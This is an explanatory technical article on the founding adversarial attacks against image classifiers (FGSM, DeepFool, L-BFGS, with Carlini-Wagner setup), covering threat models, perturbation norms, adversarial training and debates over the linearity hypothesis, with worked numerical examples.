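# The founding adversarial attacks (FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, ZOO, PGD) and the threat models behind certified patch defences

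## Adversarial examples and how an attacker's power is defined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a model that had recognised a panda now classifies it as a gibbon. Malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness, but researchers worked out most of the theory on images, where small changes are easy to make and measure.

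Five attack methods published between 2014 and 2017 shaped later research on adversarial examples: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) and PGD (projected gradient descent). They search for the altered image in different ways but share a small set of definitions. Later defences that come with a mathematical proof use the same definitions. These include defences against patch attacks, in which the attacker completely controls one small region of the image.

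### An image classifier and its gradient

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Most image files store each value in 8 bits, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255. Below, x is the list and n is its length.

An image classifier is a function that takes x and returns a label. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes Z(x), a list with one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities:

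F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier returns the first class.

Training relies on a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy J(x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ, where y is the correct label. A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with the image. This is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y), a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. If the entry for some pixel is 3, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03; if the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation,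 which computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

### The discovery of 2013

Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported adversarial examples for image-recognition networks in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013). They started from a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the nearest image x' that the network would label l:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² subject to C(x') = l and every value of x' lying in [0, 1]

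Here ‖x' − x‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers. The condition C(x') = l makes the problem hard, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives a search nothing to follow. Szegedy and co-authors replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c · ‖x' − x‖₂² + J(x', l) subject to every value of x' lying in [0, 1]

The term J(x', l) falls smoothly as the network assigns more probability to the wrong label l, so gradients can guide the search. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance from the original image. A large c keeps the result close to the original but may leave its label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but also changes the image more than necessary. The method solves the problem many times with different values of c and keeps the closest image that has the wrong label. The solver was a version of L-BFGS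 that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

The attack succeeded on AlexNet, then among the best image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarised the earlier findings in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered images were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart. Networks with other architectures or training data often misclassified the same altered images. Even softmax regression, a far simpler model, was vulnerable. The main practical drawback was that L-BFGS was too slow to produce adversarial examples in the numbers needed for training.

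### Goal, knowledge and allowed changes

Every classifier fails if the attacker may swap the picture for a different one, so a claim of robustness must state what the attacker can do. This statement, called the threat model, specifies the attacker's goal, its knowledge of the model, and the changes it may make to the input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) already used this division for attacks on malware detectors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treated the threat model as part of the defence, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the defender's claim or any experiment could.

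In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, so that C(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t beforehand and wants C(x') = t. The choice of t affects both the difficulty of the attack and the harm it does. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that confusing two ImageNet classes such as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes is easy and fairly harmless, unlike turning a dog into an aeroplane. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

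A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or can access only a different model. The outputs may be full probabilities or just the winning label, and having only the label makes it harder to find an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

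An attacker who has access only to a different model relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and colleagues described how such an attacker can collect similar data, label it by querying the target, train a surrogate classifier on those labels, and attack the surrogate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested transfer between different kinds of model, not only between neural networks, and included attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Transfer can fail in any given case, but it makes secrecy a poor defence. Carlini and Wagner cited it as a reason to assume white-box access from the start. Carlini and colleagues added an older reason from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box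 attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

The perturbation set contains every altered input that the threat model permits for a given original, and it varies by application. In the malware study by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add content to a PDF file but not remove any. For images, the set usually contains every picture within some distance ε of the original, where ε is the attacker's budget. Results obtained with different perturbation sets are not comparable, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

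### Three ways to measure a change

The change to the input is δ = x' − x. The three most common norms, or measures of size, in the literature are L0, L2 and L∞. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the p = 2 case of the Lp norm, which raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L∞ is the limit as p grows.

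Take a grey-scale image with four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and alter it to x' = (0.20, 0.53, 0.70, 0.86). The change is (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04). Two pixels changed, so L0 is 2. The L2 norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the L∞ norm is 0.04. Two other changes to the same image have the same L2 norm but differ in the rest:

| Change δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
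| (0.05, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, −0.025) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

An L∞ budget of 0.03 allows only the change in the last row, and an L0 budget of 1 allows only the change to a single pixel. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attack is possible. The differences are larger on real images. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values. Changing every value by 8/255, a common L∞ budget, produces an L2 norm of about 16, while turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white produces an L2 norm of only 1.

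### Norms as stand-ins for eyesight

Researchers chose norms to stand in for human perception. They reasoned that a small enough change leaves the content of a picture alone, so the correct label stays the same and any new label is an error. For L∞, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that 8-bit images already discard differences below 1/255, so a classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. Budgets today are often larger. At 8/255, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.067 on a learned measure of visual difference, close to the 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it.

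Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three norms. They wrote that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity", and said they used these three because earlier work had. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms, and that half of those did so because other papers had.

Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption. Participants looked at a photograph and strengthened a change step by step until they could just see a difference. On a picture of a cat, one change altered 288 red values at scattered points and another altered the same number around the eyes. At equal strength the two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, so if any such norm matched perception, people should have noticed both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the change around the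 eyes at 37 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and the scattered change at 62. The study covered only three photographs and 42 people, who could look back at the original, which a real inspector often cannot do. Still, the gap is wide, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the assumption for every p. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives an example of the reverse mismatch, a slight rotation that is almost invisible to people but very large in an Lp norm.

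Another criticism of norm limits is that they are unrealistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should give at least one plausible scenario for it, and few real attackers have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of an original. Carlini and colleagues conceded that norm limits match real threats poorly but defended their use. The limits are exact, so people can test claims against them, and a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. A model that withstands these changes may still fail against other attacks, such as a patch attack, which can set the pixels within a limited area to any value.

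### Smallest change or greatest loss

Once the threat model is fixed, finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem, and it comes in two forms. One looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖x' − x‖ subject to C(x') ≠ y

The other fixes the budget and looks for the greatest loss within it:

maximise J(x', y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

For a targeted attack, the condition in the smallest-change problem becomes C(x') = t, and the fixed-budget attacker minimises J(x', t) instead. Both forms require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. The L-BFGS attack is a smallest-change attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) classifies DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and ZOO as smallest-change attacks, and FGSM and PGD as fixed-budget attacks.

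Biggio and colleagues gave an early argument for the fixed budget. An input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels is easy to stop, since the defender can move the decision threshold slightly, so a serious attacker uses the whole budget to cause a confident error. The smallest-change form makes measurement easier because one run covers every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new search for each value of ε. Suppose an attack on five correctly classified images finds smallest changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.04, it succeeds on three images and the model keeps 40% accuracy. At 0.06, it succeeds on four and accuracy drops to 20%.

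### What attacks and proofs establish

Neither problem has a practical exact solution for most networks. The loss rises and falls irregularly across the space of images, so a search that follows gradients can stop where no small step increases the loss, even though another image in the set has a much higher one. All five methods are approximations, so their failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

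Let ρ be the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8, then ρ is at most 0.8, and a better attack may lower this bound to 0.5. A successful attack thus gives an upper bound on robustness. If an attack finds nothing, ρ may be large, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists.

In practice, attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and found five programming errors, some of which kept attacks from running properly. Different implementations of the same attack also gave markedly different results. Some defences make gradients useless to the attacker but leave the adversarial examples in place. Random trials are no substitute for a search. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a million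 random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases.

A proof gives a lower bound on ρ. If it shows that no image within distance 0.2 of the original changes the label, then ρ is at least 0.2, whatever attack anyone invents later. Carlini and Wagner described such lower bounds as sound but much harder to obtain than attacks, and in 2016 every attempt had needed approximations.

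Attacks and proofs also bound a model's accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose a model misclassifies 450 of 1,000 images under the strongest available attack at some budget ε. Its measured robust accuracy, the share still correct under that attack, is 55%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 55%. If a proof shows that the model classifies 300 of the images correctly under every change within the same budget, its certified accuracy is 30%, and its true robust accuracy is at least 30%. The other 250 images remain undecided until a better attack finds an error or a better proof rules one out.

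## Attacks by linear approximation: FGSM and DeepFool

FGSM and DeepFool need far less computation than the L-BFGS attack of 2013. Both treat the network as linear near the image, so a simple formula gives the best change to make. FGSM applies the formula once, with a fixed budget. DeepFool applies it repeatedly until the label changes, which gives an estimate of the smallest change that fools the network.

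Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, also proposed that adversarial examples exist mainly because models behave almost linearly, a hypothesis that has held up less well than the attack.

### The best step against a linear score

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, and picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Here w is a list of n weights, one for each pixel value, b is a constant, and w·x stands for the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. When an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the score moves by exactly

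w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget ε, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term wᵢδᵢ separately by setting δᵢ to ε where wᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative, which gives δ = ε·sign(w). Each term then reaches its maximum, ε|wᵢ|, so no other change within the budget raises the score more. The total rise is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. If the average size of a weight is m, the L1 norm is mn and the score rises by εmn. An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses the sign of every δᵢ.

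In this formula, the shift in the score grows with n, the number of values in the image, while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and ε is 1/255, one step of an 8-bit image. Each value then adds about 0.00004 to the score, for a total shift of 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which is softmax for two classes, that shift multiplies the odds between the classes by about 365.

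Random noise of the same strength has very little effect. If the sign of each change is random, most of the terms cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.015. The aligned change produces a shift √n ≈ 388 times as large, although both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

### From the linear score to FGSM

A network's loss is not linear in the image, but close to x it has a linear approximation:

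J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y)·δ

The gradient takes the place of w, and the same argument gives the best step under an L∞ budget:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker runs the image forward through the network, runs backpropagation once to get the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*), can also clip the result to the valid pixel range. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for a chosen label t, with x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

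FGSM can discard the sizes of the gradient's entries because an L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full ε. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one pixel value leaves less for the others, and the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that, to first order, the best attack with an Lp budget of ε raises the loss by ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The relevant gradient norm is therefore L1 for an L∞ budget and L2 for an L2 budget.

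### What one step did to the networks of 2014

FGSM produced the image of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon. Here ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

Goodfellow and colleagues made most of their measurements on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1, with ε measured on rescaled pixel values.

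A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the MNIST changes are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without trouble. The results therefore show that the classifiers make errors a person would not make, but not that the changes escape notice, as they do in the panda image.

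The clearest case is logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s. Because this model is actually linear, FGSM finds the optimal perturbation exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

If direction is what matters, training on random noise should give little protection, because noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with two control experiments, in which they trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, then attacked them with FGSM. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise was +ε or −ε at each pixel and 90.4% when it was uniform between −ε and ε, compared with 89.4% for the undefended network.

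### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM is cheap enough to run inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

Adversarial training recomputes the altered images as the parameters change, so the network always trains against attacks on its current state. This reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Examples made for the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, and examples made for the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the original.

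Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on clean digit images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it.

For logistic regression, the effect of this training has an exact form. Write the label as y = +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The worst change within the budget lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss on altered images becomes

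log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·f(x)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the penalty fades once the model classifies an image with a wide margin, whereas weight decay applies whatever the margin. In practice, adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well on the maxout network, while weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

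Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the counterpart for deep networks. To first order, the FGSM loss is J + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, so the equal-weight average of the ordinary and FGSM losses is J + (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ‖₁. FGSM training therefore penalises large gradients at the training images. This penalty constrains the loss only to first order, and attacks that take many small steps later defeated networks trained this way.

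### DeepFool and the distance to a boundary

FGSM needs a budget set in advance, which may be far larger than a given image requires. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead aims to measure the smallest change that alters the classification. The starting point is again the linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b. Its decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in n dimensions.

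To bring the image onto the boundary, a change r must satisfy w·r = −f(x). The dot product w·r can never exceed ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂ in size, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. It reaches this minimum only when it points along w. Putting r = c·w into w·r = −f(x) gives c = −f(x)/‖w‖₂², and therefore

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

Geometrically, the attacker drops a perpendicular from the image to the hyperplane.

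A neural network's f is nonlinear, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point and repeats the step. Each round moves the input to the boundary of the linear approximation, until the predicted label changes. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

A one-pixel example shows that DeepFool's steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, or go further past it than necessary. If f(x) = x² − 0.25 and the pixel starts at 1, the successive points are 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.5002, which approach the boundary at 0.5 but never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this in practice and multiplied the final change by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, which here moves the pixel across the boundary to about 0.49. If instead f(x) = 0.5 − x² and the pixel starts at 0.5, the first step lands on 0.75, past the boundary at 0.707, and the loop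 stops. DeepFool returns a change of 0.25, although 0.207 would have been enough.

### One example through both methods

Let w = (3, −4) and b = 1.5, and let the image have two pixels, both at 0.5. The score is f(x) = 1.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 1, so the attacker has to lower it by 1.

FGSM shifts the two pixels by (−ε, ε), against the signs of the weights, which lowers the score by ε(3 + 4) = 7ε. The attack fails at ε = 0.1, where the score is still 0.3, and succeeds at ε = 0.2, where it is −0.4. The smallest L∞ budget that reaches the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143.

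DeepFool computes ‖w‖₂² = 9 + 16 = 25 and r = −(3, −4)/25 = (−0.12, 0.16). Adding r moves the image to (0.38, 0.66), where the score is zero. The L2 norm of r is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2. After the overshoot, the norm is 0.204 and the score is −0.02.

An attacker who can change only one pixel should choose the one whose weight is larger in magnitude. Raising the second pixel by 0.25 lowers the score by 4 × 0.25 = 1, while the first pixel would have to fall by 1/3 for the same effect.

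| Smallest change in | Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (DeepFool) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| L∞ (sign step) | (−0.143, 0.143) | 2 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| L0 (one pixel) | (0, 0.25) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

All three changes reach the same boundary, and each is the smallest by its own measure. The differences are slight with two pixels of similar weight, but with many thousands of pixels and very uneven gradients, a sign step can be much longer in L2 than the perpendicular step.

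### More than two classes, and other norms

With several classes, the image has a boundary with each of them, and the attacker should head for the nearest. Write fₖ for the logit of class k and c for the original label. DeepFool then repeats the following loop:

1. For every other class k, compute the gap in logits, gₖ = fₖ(x) − f_c(x), and its gradient vₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x).
2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary as |gₖ|/‖vₖ‖₂ and pick the class l with the smallest value.
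3. Add the step |g_l| v_l/‖v_l‖₂² to the image.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise start again from the new point.

DeepFool moves towards the class whose boundary it estimates to be nearest, which is not always the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits are 5 for the original class, 4 for class B and 2 for class C. The gap to B is 1, and if that gap has a gradient of length 2, the boundary with B is about 1/2 = 0.5 away. The gap to C is 3, but if that gap has a gradient of length 10, the boundary with C is about 3/10 = 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves towards C.

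The loop computes a gradient for every class it considers, so implementations such as CleverHans's let the user limit the number of classes. Papernot and colleagues list DeepFool only as an untargeted attack because it chooses the class itself.

For other norms, the loop stays the same but the distance formula changes. Under an Lp norm, the distance is |gₖ|/‖vₖ‖q, with p and q paired as before. Under L∞, the distance is |gₖ|/‖vₖ‖₁, and the step is that distance times sign(vₖ). FGSM also takes a sign step, but DeepFool computes the step's length for each image and takes its direction from the gap between two logits instead of from the loss.

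### How the attacks compared

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each attack's change by the L2 norm of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. They ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on a laptop and the two ImageNet networks on a graphics card. Each cell below gives the average relative change and the time per image.

| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
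|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | no figure |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no figure |

DeepFool matched or slightly beat L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time, usually in fewer than three iterations. Against GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.0019 of the image's Euclidean norm, about 25 times smaller than FGSM's 0.047. It took ten times as long as FGSM per image.

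The comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage for two reasons. First, the table measures changes in L2, but FGSM is an L∞ attack. Second, DeepFool found a separate change for each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole set, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, so easy images received much more change than they needed. When the team repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests in L∞, the gap shrank to a factor of between two and three. For LeNet on MNIST, the figures were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM. DeepFool still has a clear advantage, but much of the factor of 25 comes from the choice of measure and the shared ε.

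Choosing the wrong attack can also mislead a defender. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their networks for five more rounds on altered images only. DeepFool examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and slightly lowered their error on clean images. FGSM examples raised the error on clean images, from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network, and sometimes reduced robustness. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2014 result they seem to contradict, because Goodfellow and colleagues kept clean images in the mix and trained with a different loss. The damage probably came from the size of the changes. When the team doubled or tripled DeepFool's changes before training, robustness fell too, and some enlarged changes actually turned a 1 into a 7. Testing an FGSM-trained network with FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool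 detected.

### Why DeepFool can miss the smallest change

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm: in each round it takes the shortest step from the current point to the nearest approximate boundary, without checking whether the steps add up to a short path from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that it may not find the smallest change. The size of the change it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

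*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), co-written by one of DeepFool's inventors, tested whether DeepFool finds the smallest L2 change that fools a CIFAR-10 network. The smallest change ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. Shrinking such a change even slightly should restore the original label, but DeepFool's changes mostly kept working until they had shrunk to about 0.9 of their length, so they typically went too far. Many also met the boundary at a slant.

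The slant arises because each step is perpendicular to a boundary approximated at a different point, so the sum of the steps need not be perpendicular to the last of these boundaries. SuperDeepFool adds a correction after DeepFool crosses the boundary. It projects the total change onto the direction of the gradient there and resumes from the resulting point. This reduced the median L2 norm from 0.15 to 0.10 but required 32 gradient computations instead of 14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also proved, for two classes, that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if it is close enough and the gradient neither vanishes nor changes too fast. Their theorem gives no guarantee about the angle, so even then the change may be longer than necessary. The Carlini-Wagner attack had already found smaller changes with a slower search.

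### What the linear explanation accounts for

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the near-linearity of deep networks. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, but this also lets small changes to many pixels add up to the total εmn. Before 2014, the common guess was that adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity, perhaps as tiny pockets scattered through the space of images.

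Several observations fit this account. Softmax regression, which has no non-linear layers, fails almost completely. Along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network change in nearly straight lines as ε grows, and the network gives wrong labels over long unbroken ranges of ε rather than in small pockets. Transfer of an example from one network to another is also less surprising if a whole range of directions works. If the account is right, a strongly non-linear model should behave differently. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only to inputs close to stored templates, still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but their average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

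Goodfellow and colleagues also tested why models agree on the wrong label. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and compared its labels with those of other models, counting only examples that both models misclassified. Softmax regression chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, which is not linear, did so 54.3% of the time, still well above chance, so shared linear behaviour explains much of the agreement but not all of it. Rival explanations had less support. An ensemble of twelve networks still had 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and a model trained to represent the digits themselves, not just their labels, had 97.5% error under attack.

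Mathematical support came later, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), which studied networks with random weights and n inputs. It showed that as n grows, the output and the length of its gradient both stay roughly constant in size, and the gradient barely changes direction within any distance much shorter than the image's length, ‖x‖₂. The function is therefore nearly linear over a wide region, and one step of about ‖x‖₂/√n is very likely to flip the sign of the output. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) contains a related proof for deeper networks whose layers narrow sharply, using a continuous path along the gradient instead of one step. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to networks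 with many layers. It also notes that earlier geometric arguments, which showed that most points in high dimensions lie close to some boundary, explain why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient step finds them.

For n = 150,528 inputs, 1/√n is 0.0026, the same order of magnitude as DeepFool's 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. The match is only suggestive, because the theorems contain constant factors and concern untrained networks.

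### Does the number of pixels matter?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as images grow, so the shift εmn grows more slowly than n. Engineers normally start training with random weights of variance 1/n, which keeps the scores at a steady size. This makes m proportional to 1/√n and the shift proportional to ε√n. In the earlier example, m would be about 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the shift 1.2 instead of 5.9. A shift of 1.2 is still large, because such a model's scores are mostly below 1 in size when pixel values are around 0.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for many common architectures before training, and in experiments it persisted after training unless they strongly penalised large gradients.

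Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument from dimension. They wrote that the original score w·x also grows with n, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier on each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is almost the same change per pixel.

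Whether more pixels help the attacker depends on how the weights relate to the image. If they are unrelated, as at the start of training, w·x grows like √n in the number of pixels n, while the attack's effect grows like n, so more pixels help. If the weights follow a large smooth pattern that is present in the image, both grow like n and extra pixels make no difference. Enlarging a digit almost guarantees the second case, because the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that more pixels always help the attacker, but it provides little evidence about photographs in which extra resolution adds real detail.

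### Linear classifiers that resist, and tilted boundaries

A second experiment by Tanay and Griffin gave stronger evidence against the hypothesis. They generated 100-by-100-pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its decision, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples despite its 10,000 inputs, which contradicts the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity in high dimensions is sufficient to produce them.

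Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial examples depend on the angle of the boundary. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and training fixes the boundary only where there is data. For example, if two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify them equally well. The first boundary is a distance of 1 from the class centres. The second is tilted almost along the data, and is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the centres. In their experiments, weak regularisation let the boundary tilt and produced strong adversarial examples, while strong regularisation moved it back towards the midline between the class averages. This account keeps the linear arithmetic but attributes adversarial examples to weights that the data does not constrain. Their analysis covers linear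 classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

### Where curvature defeats a single step

On ordinary trained networks, a single gradient step is a much weaker attack than many small ones, whereas the two would do nearly equally well if networks were as linear as the hypothesis suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, 11.0% under the L∞ version of DeepFool, and 0.2% under PGD, which took 20 small gradient steps. Nearly every image that survived FGSM therefore had an adversarial example within the budget that the linear approximation missed.

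Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found similar signs on ImageNet. They compared the directions of a one-step and a multi-step change by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the Inception v3 network, the average cosine was only 0.13. They also tried using half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient. For a budget of 16/256, this raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. The loss surface is evidently bumpier at the image than a short distance away, so the gradient at the image can be a poor direction for the attack.

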